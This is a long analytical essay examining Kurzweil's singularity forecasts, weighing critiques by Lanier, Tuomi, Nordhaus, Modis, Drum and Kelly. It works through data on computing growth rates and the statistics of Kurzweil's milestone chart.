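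If the estimate is right, it supports much of what Lanier said. Between 2001 and 2030, hardware that doubles every year improves about 500 million times, while programmers who double their output every six years become about 28 times as productive. Both quantities grow exponentially, as Kurzweil said, but so does the gap between them, which was Lanier's complaint. Kurzweil proposed to get around the gap by copying the brain. The brain is also his answer on algorithms. It thinks with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so a steep rise in the computation that algorithms need cannot rule out intelligence. That rise may still make it slow to find the algorithms the brain uses.

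Lanier had blamed the stagnation of transport on lock-in, in which existing roads and cars commit a society to building more of them. Kurzweil replies that the Internet also needs enormous infrastructure, yet keeps expanding. He argues that transport had reached the top of its S-curve because communication increasingly met the needs that travel used to meet, as when people held a virtual meeting instead of flying to one.

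This answer has two weaknesses. First, airline passenger numbers more than doubled between 2000 and 2019 while communication got vastly cheaper, so the demand for travel had not gone away. Second, the answer narrows the law. Kurzweil explains that transport doesn't count because it is "specifically the processing and movement of information" that grows exponentially. This is already the narrower law of his 2024 book, and it is much easier to defend than the one in his 2001 essay. But most of the singularity's promised effects are on bodies, materials and lifespan, and Kurzweil has to show that the law carries over to them.

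Kurzweil also corrects Lanier on dates. The manifesto puts the change at about 2020, and the postscript puts it about a quarter of the way into the century. Kurzweil's position was that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by 2020, that the software would take until about 2030, and that the singularity would come in perhaps 2040 or 2050. Lanier had conflated the hardware date with the date of the singularity. The correction is fair, and it shows that the two differed over software, because Kurzweil allows only the ten years from 2020 to 2030 for software to catch up. If programmers' productivity doubled every six years, it would roughly triple in that decade.

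### Was artificial intelligence an "intellectual mistake"?

Lanier argues not only that intelligent software will be slow to arrive, but that the whole enterprise of AI rests on "an intellectual mistake". He traces the mistake to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing took a machine's success to mean that it had become more like a person, but Lanier points out that the person might have become more like a machine. He says people already make themselves stupid to make software look smart. Americans borrow money they don't need to get better credit ratings from crude programs, and people put up with word processors that wrongly guess what they mean to type.

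Fabulich replied sarcastically that everybody must then hate Google, which also guesses what people want. Kurzweil complained that critics stop calling anything AI once it works, and listed programs that already guided missiles, read electrocardiograms and made investment decisions. But Moss agreed with Lanier that the promise of AI was producing poor software in the meantime.

Lanier was wrong about what AI research could achieve. As of 2026, AI systems hold open-ended conversations, write and repair large programs, and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. His argument about the Turing test may still apply to some conversations, where a lonely or careless user can credit a program with more intelligence than it has. But it cannot explain a proof that a proof-checking program accepts, because no human judge has lowered any standard. AI systems also do some of the maintenance that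 was supposed to keep people employed on Lanier's planet of helpdesks.

Lanier mocked the hope that a neural network would grow large on top of an ordinary operating system, but that hope came much nearer to the truth than he expected. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, and a small change in one usually changes the output only slightly. Training makes many such small changes, in the directions that improve the output. Lanier had seen this smoothness in genes and found it lacking in software. He was largely right about programs that people write line by line, but the field advanced by relying on neural networks instead. In his reply, Kurzweil had named neural networks as one way to make a system more complex without making it more brittle, though he expected much of their design to come from studying the brain.

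One of Lanier's complaints has held up better. He wrote that many AI researchers had given up trying to understand how their programs worked and were hoping that useful ones would evolve, which made the field more of a craft than a science. Developers of today's largest networks can measure what their systems do far better than they can explain how the systems do it.

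## Ilkka Tuomi on whether computing really grew exponentially

Lanier and Kurzweil disagreed about software, but both assumed that hardware doubles in power at regular intervals. Ilkka Tuomi, who had spent fourteen years at the Nokia Research Center, checked whether it does. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), he concluded that the popular versions of the law had never been valid. In a second paper, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003), he applied the criticism to Kurzweil's computing curve for the whole twentieth century.

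### Several laws under one name

Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, wrote in 1965 about the number of components on a chip. Adding components to a simple chip barely changes the cost of making it, so the cost per component falls until chips become so crowded that they begin to fail in manufacture. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between. Moore estimated that this number was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and he expected it to double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. By then he was also counting components on the most complex chip anyone could make, a different measure from the number that gave the lowest cost per component.

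Moore said the famous figure of 18 months came not from him but from a colleague at Intel, who had combined the two-year rule with the rise in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. When two quantities multiply, their rates of doubling add. If transistors double every 24 months and clock speed every 72, the product doubles every 18, because 1/24 + 1/72 = 1/18. Tuomi doubts this origin because clock speeds rose slowly in the 1980s. But he also reports that they grew about fourfold in the first decade of his data, or one doubling every five years, which is fast enough for the product to double about every 17 months.

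Writers then applied the 18-month doubling time to the speed of processors, the power of whole computers and the price of computing. These can change at different rates. The cost per transistor falls when a manufacturer fits more transistors onto a chip that costs the same. But a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as fast if the extra ones only store data, and a computer with a faster chip may still be slowed by its disk. Prices also depend on competition and demand. Tuomi points out that over forty years, doubling every year gives a result about 100 million times larger than doubling every three years.

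### What the data showed

Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion. Moore's 1975 rule of doubling every two years would have produced 52 million, so it was nearly right over the whole period. But growth was uneven. Tuomi found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 processor, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The count then rose sharply, largely because Intel began putting memory on the same chip. In 1998 one version of the Celeron had 7.5 million transistors, and its successor a couple of months later had 19 million.

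Speed grew more slowly. The number of instructions Intel's processors carried out per second took a little over three years to double. Tuomi warns that this measure means little by itself, because one instruction may handle a single bit or a thousand.

He also found that people who draw these charts have some freedom in placing the points. A few such choices can make an uneven trend look like a straight line. For example, 16-kilobit memory chips were available in 1976, but 1983 is a better date if the chart is meant to show when manufacturers shipped them in volume.

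For prices, Tuomi relied on economists who estimate what buyers pay for each feature of a computer and then work out how fast the price of a fixed set of features falls. But he miscalculated how long prices took to halve. A price that falls 41 percent in a year is multiplied by 0.59, so it halves in 16 months. Tuomi gives 24 months, which is how long something growing by 41 percent a year takes to double. Kurzweil found the same mistake in other figures of Tuomi's. The table corrects it for desktop computers sold in the United States.

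| Period | Yearly fall in price | Halving time in Tuomi's paper | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

With the correction, prices in the late 1990s fell faster than the 18-month rule requires, so Tuomi's outright rejection of the economic version of the law is wrong for those years. His other finding still holds, because the halving time shrank from 42 months to 16, so the rate was not constant. Economists also disagreed about the rate, and a different method put the yearly fall between 1995 and 2000 at 17 percent, which means prices halved every 45 months.

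### An industry with unusually good customers

Strictly exponential growth happens without outside help, in proportion to what is already there, like money in a savings account. Kurzweil's model treats computing in much the same way. Tuomi thought the chip industry had come close to this for a few decades because demand had hardly limited it. Designing a new chip for every purpose would have been too expensive, but a microprocessor is general-purpose, so customers do most of the design work when they write software for it. Whenever the market looked full, somebody found a new use for chips: first calculators, later the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

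Progress faltered when no new use appeared in time. In the mid-1980s, demand was about a third of what customers had forecast. Prices collapsed, and Intel stopped making the main type of computer memory rather than spend $400 million on new facilities. Tuomi concluded that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter", and predicted that exponential growth in computing would end soon because the industry had become too large a part of the economy.

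His timing was off, because smartphones and then AI created enormous new demand for chips. But both fit his explanation that the industry depends on inventions from outside it, with no guarantee of another. The economist Arnold Kling made a similar point about Kurzweil's forecast, arguing that the technologies that replace shrinking chips need not get cheaper at the old rate.

### Kurzweil's reply

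Emerson (2003), in *Technological Acceleration*, announced that Kurzweil would debate Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton at a conference at Stanford. Kurzweil also answered in writing that year. As a student at MIT in 1967, he had used an IBM 7094, which cost several million dollars and carried out 250,000 instructions per second. His 2003 notebook cost $2,000 and carried out a billion. He counted 22 doublings of price-performance in 36 years, or one every 20 months. He added that the cost of a transistor had halved about every 1.6 years. He also said that a straight line on a logarithmic chart means exponential growth whatever its slope, and on that view it hardly matters whether the doubling time is 18 months or three years.

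Those two machines show that progress in computing is real, and Tuomi hadn't denied it. Kurzweil accused him of trying to prove that information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)", but Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, points out that Tuomi made no such claim. Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, for growth at a constant rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely, for growth that looks roughly straight on a logarithmic chart.

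Comparing two machines can't settle that disagreement, because growth between them could have been smooth or very uneven. Kurzweil's example also has the dating problem that Tuomi described. IBM introduced the 7094 in 1962, and counting from that year, the 22 doublings took 41 years, or about 22 months each.

Kurzweil is right that the slope doesn't determine whether growth is exponential, but it does determine when things happen, so any argument that predicts a date depends on it too. A thousandfold improvement takes ten years if computing doubles every year, fifteen if it doubles every 18 months, and thirty if it doubles every three years. Kling made this point about Tuomi's figures, which he summarised as a doubling time of perhaps three years.

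### Faster machines and better chess

In the same reply, Kurzweil conceded that exponential gains in computing often produce only linear gains in usefulness, and gave chess ratings as an example. Each further step in a search through chess moves multiplies the work, so a computer several times as fast can search only one step further. When programs improved mainly by searching deeper, doubling a computer's speed added roughly 50 to 70 rating points, whether it was slow or fast to begin with.

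Kurzweil could have defended himself better here, because the rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. At 60 points per doubling of speed, each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.4, so the odds grow roughly as the square root of computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, the odds do too. Whether the computer's progress counts as linear or exponential therefore depends on whether it is measured in rating points or in odds.

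The concession still damages the wider argument, because Kurzweil's mathematical model depends on discoveries keeping pace with computing power. If research is like chess, each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount to the rate of discovery. With steady spending, knowledge then grows roughly like t log t, barely faster than a straight line. Even a square-root relation, like the one between speed and the odds of winning, falls short of exponential growth. Kurzweil therefore needs evidence beyond the hardware data to show that designing computers differs from playing chess.

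Evidence from the wider economy gives the concession some support. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, asked whether slower progress in computing could explain why productivity growth in many countries had slowed since the mid-2000s. They concluded that a shortage of computing power was not holding productivity back, and that skills and organisation were the more likely obstacles. Tweney, in *Does Moore's Law still hold true?*, a magazine column responding to Tuomi's first paper, had similarly advised businesses to learn to use the tools they already had.

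### The break around 1944

The economist William Nordhaus collected better evidence than either man had. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006, by how fast they did standard tasks. One unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For early machines, he mostly had to rely on addition times. For modern ones he used benchmarks, which are sets of test programs, and he linked the different measures into one series. As a check, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. By this test, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, compared with 410 billion in the linked series.

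Nordhaus found that computing had improved by a total factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. The lower figures are for speed alone, and the higher ones are for the cost of a computation relative to the cost of an hour's work.

On price, Nordhaus is closer to Kurzweil than to Tuomi. His yearly rates add up to about 25 doublings of computing per dollar between 1967 and 2003, after inflation. Kurzweil had 22, and would have had about two more if he had allowed for inflation. Nordhaus also explains that the price studies Tuomi used gave slower rates because they follow whole computers, not just processors. In late 2005 the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop, and the case, ports and drives were not getting cheaper nearly as fast.

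But the growth wasn't steady. Nordhaus used a statistical model to find the year in which the trend changed most sharply. The best fit was 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. The next table compares his results with the double exponential that Kurzweil fitted to his own data in 2005.

| Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar, Nordhaus | The same, by Kurzweil's formula |
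|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | over a century | 37 months (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months | 24 months |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months | 21 months |
| 1975–1985 | 39 months | 18 months |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months | 14 months |

The two agree in the last row and disagree most in the first. By Kurzweil's formula, computing became about 25,000 times cheaper between 1900 and 1945. Nordhaus's trend for the same years shows an improvement of about 30 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. He considers the prices and speeds of only 12 pre-1940 machines reasonably reliable, and estimates of their performance differ by as much as a factor of three, but errors of that size could not hide a 25,000-fold gain. Kurzweil's early data also have problems. His oldest point, which he enters under 1900, is Charles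 Babbage's Analytical Engine, which was never built.

The break weakens Kurzweil's third step, the handover from one paradigm to the next, more than it weakens the claim that computing has improved enormously. His smooth curve is supposed to run through five paradigms, but two of them, electromechanical calculators and relays, belong almost entirely to the slow period. The fast growth began with electronics, so it covers only vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the two handovers between them. Growth didn't accelerate steadily through those handovers either. The doubling time lengthened from 18 months to 39 between 1945 and 1985, and Nordhaus couldn't explain why. The change to electronics made growth much faster, which shows that a new paradigm can change the rate drastically, but a successor to today's chips could just as well slow it.

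Kurzweil can still say that growth has been faster than exponential over the long run, because a slow century was followed by a fast one. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reaches that conclusion for all the measures of performance it examines. It tests several formulas for such growth, only some of which go to infinity at a finite date, and finds that there is not yet enough data to choose among them. Exponential growth that switched from a slow rate to a faster one would also fit the past about as well as a smooth curve does, and it would give no reason to expect further acceleration.

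### The trend since 2000

After 2000, growth stopped accelerating and began to slow. For decades, engineers could shrink transistors without increasing the power that each square millimetre of chip consumed. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended around 2004. Faster chips then ran too hot, so clock speeds stalled and manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on one chip instead. Rieber notes that Kurzweil's 2005 book had included an industry projection that clock speed would keep rising exponentially until 2016.

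Extra cores help a computer do many jobs at once but do little for a single job that can't be divided. Coyle and Hampton therefore measured the two separately. They extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 with industry benchmarks and the prices of individual chips, and added graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed for video games and which AI developers adopted because they do thousands of simple calculations side by side. Converted into doubling times, their estimates for computing per dollar are:

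| Period | Ordinary processor, one job | Ordinary processor, many jobs | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 4.8 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 12.5 years | 5.9 years | 3.7 years |

The ordinary-processor columns are for whole-number arithmetic. The 12.5-year figure is very uncertain, and the pandemic's chip shortages may have slowed improvement in the last few years. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s in their summary, but in every version of their index, even those with GPUs, the rate of improvement had already fallen by about half after 2005. Under Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time should have been less than a year by then.

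Progress in memory and storage slowed as well. For about twenty years, manufacturers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years. Rieber reports that they doubled it only once from 2006 to 2010. Hard disks became cheaper for about three decades, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011. Prices then rose, and afterward stayed nearly flat for some years. Kurzweil had written that "every aspect" of information technology was growing exponentially. In 2014 Rieber found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, which is the narrower claim that Kurzweil usually defends.

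Specialised chips have kept the overall figures high, such as the 11,200-fold gain since 2005 in Kurzweil's 2024 book. In Coyle and Hampton's data, computing per dollar improved about 28-fold on ordinary processors between 2005 and 2022, even on the many-jobs measure, and about 70-fold on GPUs from 2006. A gain in the thousands must therefore come largely from comparing one kind of machine at the start with another at the end. Kurzweil would call that switch a change of paradigm, and it is a real gain for anyone whose problem suits the new chips. Still, the gain he reports is smaller than he expected. His 2005 formula gives a factor of about 220,000 for the eighteen years to 2023, about twenty times as much.

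AI chips have since become much faster, but also much more expensive. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The B200, which reached customers around the start of 2025, performs about 2,250 trillion, seven times as many. Typical reported prices were $10,000 to $15,000 for the A100 and $30,000 to $40,000 for the B200. A dollar therefore bought roughly two to four times as much computing, a doubling every two and a half to five and a half years. The B200 can also do 4-bit operations four times as fast, and these are less precise but good enough for many AI tasks. The doubling time falls to between one and two years only if they are counted as equal to the A100's 16-bit operations.

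## The chart of historical milestones

The computing data cover about a century, but Kurzweil's argument begins with the claim that change has been accelerating since life began. His main evidence for this is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which appears in several versions in *The Singularity Is Near*. It drew more ridicule than any other graph in the book, because extending its line to the present gives a very strange result.

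### How to read the chart

The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, from billions on the left to ten on the right. The vertical axis shows the number of years from that milestone to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so the chart is a log-log plot. In one version of the data, farming began 11,000 years ago, and the next milestone, writing and the wheel, came 4,907 years ago. Farming is therefore plotted at 11,000 on the horizontal axis and 6,093 on the vertical axis.

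On Kurzweil's chart, the milestones fall close to a straight diagonal line from the origin of life at the upper left to the personal computer at the lower right. The line slopes down because the nearer an event is to the present, the shorter the wait for the next one. If milestones had come at regular intervals, all the points would be at the same height.

Lanier had already accused Kurzweil of choosing points to fit his curves. Kurzweil answered in the book with another version of the chart, using events from fifteen lists, including those of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. In an admiring blog post, panoramagr (2008) treats this as a reply to the charge and reports that the result, "once again, is a straight line".

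### Where the dates came from

The fifteen lists came from Theodore Modis, who was surprised by how Kurzweil used them. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, explains that he had collected fourteen lists for two of his own articles and had not managed to make them all independent. One consisted of his own guesses. Another, by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, had arrived without dates, so Modis added them. The other twelve lists heavily influenced both. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted on the Internet. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole range from the Big Bang to the present, and most of the others covered only their authors' specialities. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of thirteen of the others, so it added no evidence.

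The averaging also shaped the result. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, pooled 302 dates and sorted them into periods that get longer, on a logarithmic scale, the further back they lie. He chose the periods so that each contained one cluster of dates, and he used the peak of each cluster as a "canonical milestone". This procedure favours milestones spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that spacing produces the diagonal.

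Modis printed all the lists, so anyone can check how much acceleration each one contains. Sagan's is a "Cosmic Calendar" that compresses 15 billion years into one year, so a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. Fifteen entries in a row, from the first worms to the early relatives of humans, are 40 or 50 million years apart. Ten more, from the first dynasties of the Near East to the Renaissance, are 400 or 500 years apart. Sagan apparently filled in one event per day and later one per second. His milestones don't accelerate within either stretch, and the gaps shrink from one stretch to the other because he changed units.

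Some of the specialists' lists are just as steady. In a table from a 1991 symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, six entries from the first invertebrates to the first flowering plants are each 100 million years apart. A list of fourteen human and near-human species covers more than four million years, and its gaps do not clearly shrink. Much of the diagonal appears only when lists like these are joined, because geologists count in hundreds of millions of years, anthropologists in hundreds of thousands and historians in centuries. Modis noticed that major events had come at a "rather constant rate" between about 800 million and 20 million years ago, which he explained as a plateau between two bursts of acceleration.

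Other critics objected to particular choices. Rationally Speaking (2011), a philosophy and science blog, called the canonical milestones "an arbitrary assemblage" and questioned why rock art and the first flowering plants belonged on the same line. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil’s exponential mythology* (2009) asked why a chart with stone tools and personal computers had no aeroplanes, nuclear weapons or Moon landings. Kurzweil could add those without weakening his case, since more twentieth-century events would make the recent gaps even shorter. But this is also a problem for the chart, because the length of a gap depends on how many events the compiler includes.

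### Drum and Kelly extend the line

Kevin Drum, a political blogger, agreed with Kurzweil that computers would become intelligent within a few decades. But in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he complained that the milestone chart "cheats: it stops about 30 years ago". He extended the line to the previous month and concluded that major, paradigm-breaking inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. The singularity should therefore have been imminent, and Drum asked why he had to wait another forty years.

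The writer Kevin Kelly, who had commented on Lanier's essay, made this into a general argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006). Because the line is equally straight everywhere, someone who drew the chart in an earlier age would also have found that history was about to reach its climax. Kelly's example is Benjamin Franklin drawing it in 1800 (Franklin died in 1790). A chart drawn when radio was invented or when the first cities appeared would have shown the same thing. Kelly concludes that the singularity is "a phantom" that appears whenever people look back on accelerating change.

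He adds a demonstration by Philip Winston that uses ordinary axes. An exponential curve seems to rise almost vertically just before the end of the graph. If the curve continues for another ten years and the graph is redrawn to fit, the stretch that looked vertical now looks nearly flat, and the new final stretch looks vertical. If a quantity doubles every ten years, its level thirty years before the end of the graph is an eighth of its final level, whatever the final year is.

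Kelly gets some of the mathematics wrong. He writes that an exponential is a straight line on a log-log graph, but it is straight only when the time axis is linear. He also claims that any log-log graph of a function will show a singularity at the present. A series of events exactly a century apart would not, because its points would lie on a horizontal line. His conclusion also depends on the premise that people in every age would have drawn up lists whose events get closer together towards their own time.

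Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later, with a note calling a technological singularity "an ongoing illusion". His argument about graphs doesn't support so broad a claim. It shows that people cannot infer from a curve of this kind that they live at a special time, but they may have other reasons to think so, such as what their machines can do.

### Why a list of milestones makes a straight line

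The missing premise is easy to state mathematically. Suppose the events on a list happened t, t/r, t/r² and t/r³ years before the present, and so on, where r is any number greater than 1. The gap after the first event is t − t/r, or t(1 − 1/r). The gap after the next is (t/r)(1 − 1/r). Every gap is the same fraction of the event's distance from the present, and taking logarithms gives:

log(gap) = log(years before present) + log(1 − 1/r)

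This is a straight line with a slope of 1 for every value of r. A compiler who includes more events gets a smaller r, which only moves the line down.

With r = 10, the events lie 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the time of writing. In 2026, a writer could choose farming, gunpowder, television and AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. The gaps between these events are about 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and the three points form a straight diagonal line. A writer in 1926 could have drawn the same line using farming, gunpowder, the steam railway and the tank.

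The canonical milestones follow this pattern closely. They run from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago in 26 steps, so each date is on average about 2.3 times closer to the present than the one before. The gap between one milestone and the next should then be about 56 percent of the time from the earlier one to the present. The table gives a selection.

| Milestone | Years ago | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of the distance |
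|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| Cambrian explosion, life on land | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 46% |
| Farming | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Printing press, voyages to America | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Transistor, structure of DNA | 50 | 45 | 90% |

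All but two of the 26 gaps fall between 38 and 75 percent. By the same rule, an event from a month ago would be followed by a gap of about 17 days, which is not far from Drum's week. An event from an hour ago would be followed by a gap of about 34 minutes.

The blogger deepfreeze9 worked out this explanation in *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), within months of the book's publication. The longer ago an event happened, the less it interests people. Someone living in 1600 would have listed as many major events for the previous hundred years as people now list for the twentieth century, but a modern compiler reduces them to "the Reformation". Anyone who wants a timeline to cover billions of years and also include some recent events will naturally use a scale of powers of ten and spread the events fairly evenly along it. Those two aims produce the diagonal,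 whatever the true pace of history was.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had the same suspicion, although he had found an accelerating pattern himself. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* arranges 40,000 years of history into intervals that repeatedly halve and converge on about 2040. He warns readers that he may be biased, because he was born in 1963 and would like to see the event. He also notes that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary, and imagines one writing in 1525 instead, with Western printing in about 1444, Columbus 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If those intervals kept halving, they would add up to 96 years, and history would have reached its end around 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that the apparent acceleration may arise because individuals and societies give equal space in memory to ever longer stretches of the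 past.

The best evidence on the other side is a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. He and Modis worked without knowing of each other and used none of the same sources. Panov lists 20 turning points and Modis 27, and the lists overlap little between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans. Even so, Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run historical trends, found in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) that nearly the same curve fits both. He had doubted the choice and dating of the milestones in both lists until he saw how closely the curves agreed.

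The agreement makes it unlikely that either pattern is an accident of one man's sources. It doesn't rule out a shared way of choosing events, because both men were writing around the year 2000 and both wanted some twenty or thirty events to represent billions of years. Two people who choose events this way will produce nearly the same line, even if they work independently.

The quality of the fit does not help decide the question either. Korotayev reports an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit, but the points span about nine powers of ten, so even large errors hardly lower R². If every gap were either 50% longer or a third shorter than the rule predicts, R² would still be above 0.99.

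### The cow's countdown

The biologist P. Z. Myers pointed out another problem with the older part of the chart, whose milestones include the first mammals, primates, hominids and humans. In a passage quoted in Other Side Reflections' *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), he observed that cows have an ancestry with similar divisions, which kept pace with the human one for billions of years. He asked whether cows had been "on course to the Singularity" and whether they still were.

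The joke rests on how biologists classify animals. They place smaller groups inside larger ones, and each group must be younger than the one that contains it. For people, the sequence runs from mammals through primates and apes to the genus *Homo* and the modern species. For a cow, it runs from mammals (very roughly 200 million years ago) through the even-toed hoofed animals (55 million) and the cattle family (20 million) to the genus *Bos* (a few million) and domestic cattle (10,000). The gaps between these dates shrink too. Tracing the family tree of any living species this way would give a countdown to the present.

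Kurzweil has a partial defence, since he is tracing the lineage that went on to build computers. That justifies including human ancestors in a history of technology, but not treating the appearance of apes as a faster step in evolution than the appearance of mammals, as the chart does.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Kurzweil usually describes the acceleration as exponential. An exponential curve has no special point, which is why Tim Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, objects to the word "singularity". Each doubling takes the same time, so the curve never reaches infinity, whereas hyperbolic growth does so on a definite date. The formula for hyperbolic growth is:

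x = 1/(k(T − t))

Here t is the time, T the final date and k a constant. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and x grows without limit. The speed of growth is kx², so when x doubles, it grows four times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the previous one, and the total time for all the doublings is finite. In the next table, both quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

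| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic (T = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |

The milestones follow a hyperbolic trend. If the gaps between events shrink by a constant factor, growth is exponential when measured by the number of events but hyperbolic when measured in years. In 2002, three years before Drum, Modis calculated that on this trend the next milestones would come at successive intervals of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years. Within a quarter of a century they would be five days apart, and all remaining milestones would occur before about 2026. He took this as one reason to prefer an S-curve. The intervals of 14, 7 and 3½ years that Bess found absurd form the same kind of series.

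Ordinary exponential growth cannot produce the chart. In an interview for Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil spoke of "doubling the paradigm shift rate", and elsewhere he puts the doubling time at ten years. At that pace, the rate would have been about a billion times lower in 1700 than in 2000. If milestones were ten years apart in 2000, they would have been ten billion years apart in 1700, and the universe would have had time for barely one before then. Kurzweil can reply that doublings used to take longer, as the chart requires. But if doubling times keep shrinking in this proportion, the rate reaches infinity, a conclusion he rejects.

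Korotayev therefore fitted a hyperbola to the canonical milestones and found that it reaches infinity in 2029. Panov's list gave 2027, although Panov's own calculation from it gave 2004. The fitted dates depend on the last few milestones, and the early events, billions of years ago, contribute almost nothing. Moving the final date from 2029 to 2000 changes its distance from the origin of life by less than one part in a hundred million, but its distance from the Renaissance by about 5 percent. The two most recent milestones, 50 and 5 years before 2000, come from the list that Modis described as his own guesses.

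A third hyperbola, for world population, has been properly tested against later data. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that it fitted the population from the year 1 to 1958. The curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Korotayev's rounded version of their formula gives about 31 billion people in 2020, but there were under 8 billion. Growth had followed the curve for centuries before starting to fall away from it in the early 1970s. Korotayev expects the pace of major change to fall away from its curve in the same way, so he reads the date of a mathematical singularity as a sign that a trend is about to end.

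Modis has also tried to check the forecast for milestones. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that none had appeared in 2008, 2015 or 2018, when the accelerating trend required them. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) then added AI to the list and ranked it with the Internet. A believer in the trend could easily date that milestone to 2015 or 2018, since researchers made important advances in AI around both years. The forecast can hardly fail if whoever compiles the list decides afterwards which events count and when they happened.

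### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil replied to Drum by email that "It isn't valid to extend a log-log plot," because a logarithmic time axis cannot go into the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. Projecting a trend forward, he wrote, requires a linear time axis and a check that the trend won't run into a limit. For such a projection, he referred Drum to another of his charts, which plots how long communication technologies from the telephone to the mobile phone took to reach mass use.

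He is right about the axis. It measures years before the present on a logarithmic scale, which never reaches zero, so the present cannot appear on it. But Drum had only filled in the thirty years between the end of Kurzweil's data and the month before he wrote, not extended the line into the future. If the pattern describes history, it should hold for those years too, but inventions were plainly not arriving every week.

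Changing to a linear time axis doesn't support the forecast either. Kurzweil's book includes a milestone chart with such an axis, and its points fall steeply towards the right-hand edge, as a hyperbola would, rather than forming the straight line that he says one may extend. The adoption times are a better basis for a forecast, but they measure how quickly products spread. A new product can spread faster because shops, advertising and electricity are already in place, even if fundamental inventions come no more often than before.

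In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answers Kelly by explaining that the word "singularity" is a metaphor referring to the event horizon around a black hole. Nothing is infinite there, but someone outside cannot easily see past it, and he says the future beyond the singularity is similarly hard to see. He concludes that "discussions of infinity are not relevant." He agrees with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event.

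Smooth growth can still have very unequal effects, as Kurzweil shows by returning to his example of the early Internet. Doubling from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 mattered only to a few thousand scientists, but doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed how ordinary people lived, though the two look identical on a logarithmic graph. This is a good reply to Winston's demonstration, because some network sizes matter more than others even though the scale of a graph is arbitrary.

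The event horizon is a less apt comparison, because the limit of what people can foresee moves along with them, while a black hole's horizon stays where it is when a distant observer moves. Someone in 1900 could not have described 1950 in any detail, yet there was no event horizon in 1950. Tyler also complains that futurists can't decide whether they mean a horizon or a breakdown, and quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted three meanings of the word: extremely fast change, the creation of superhuman AI, and a point beyond which prediction fails. Kurzweil's definition of the singularity is mainly about fast change and his reply to Kelly is mainly about the failure of prediction, though one could happen without the other.

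His position is consistent if he gives up infinity and relies on thresholds, as in the Internet example. But then the milestones have no part in choosing 2045, because nothing on their chart marks a threshold. The date has to come from comparing computers with brains. The title "Countdown to Singularity" therefore implies that the chart can do something its author says it cannot.

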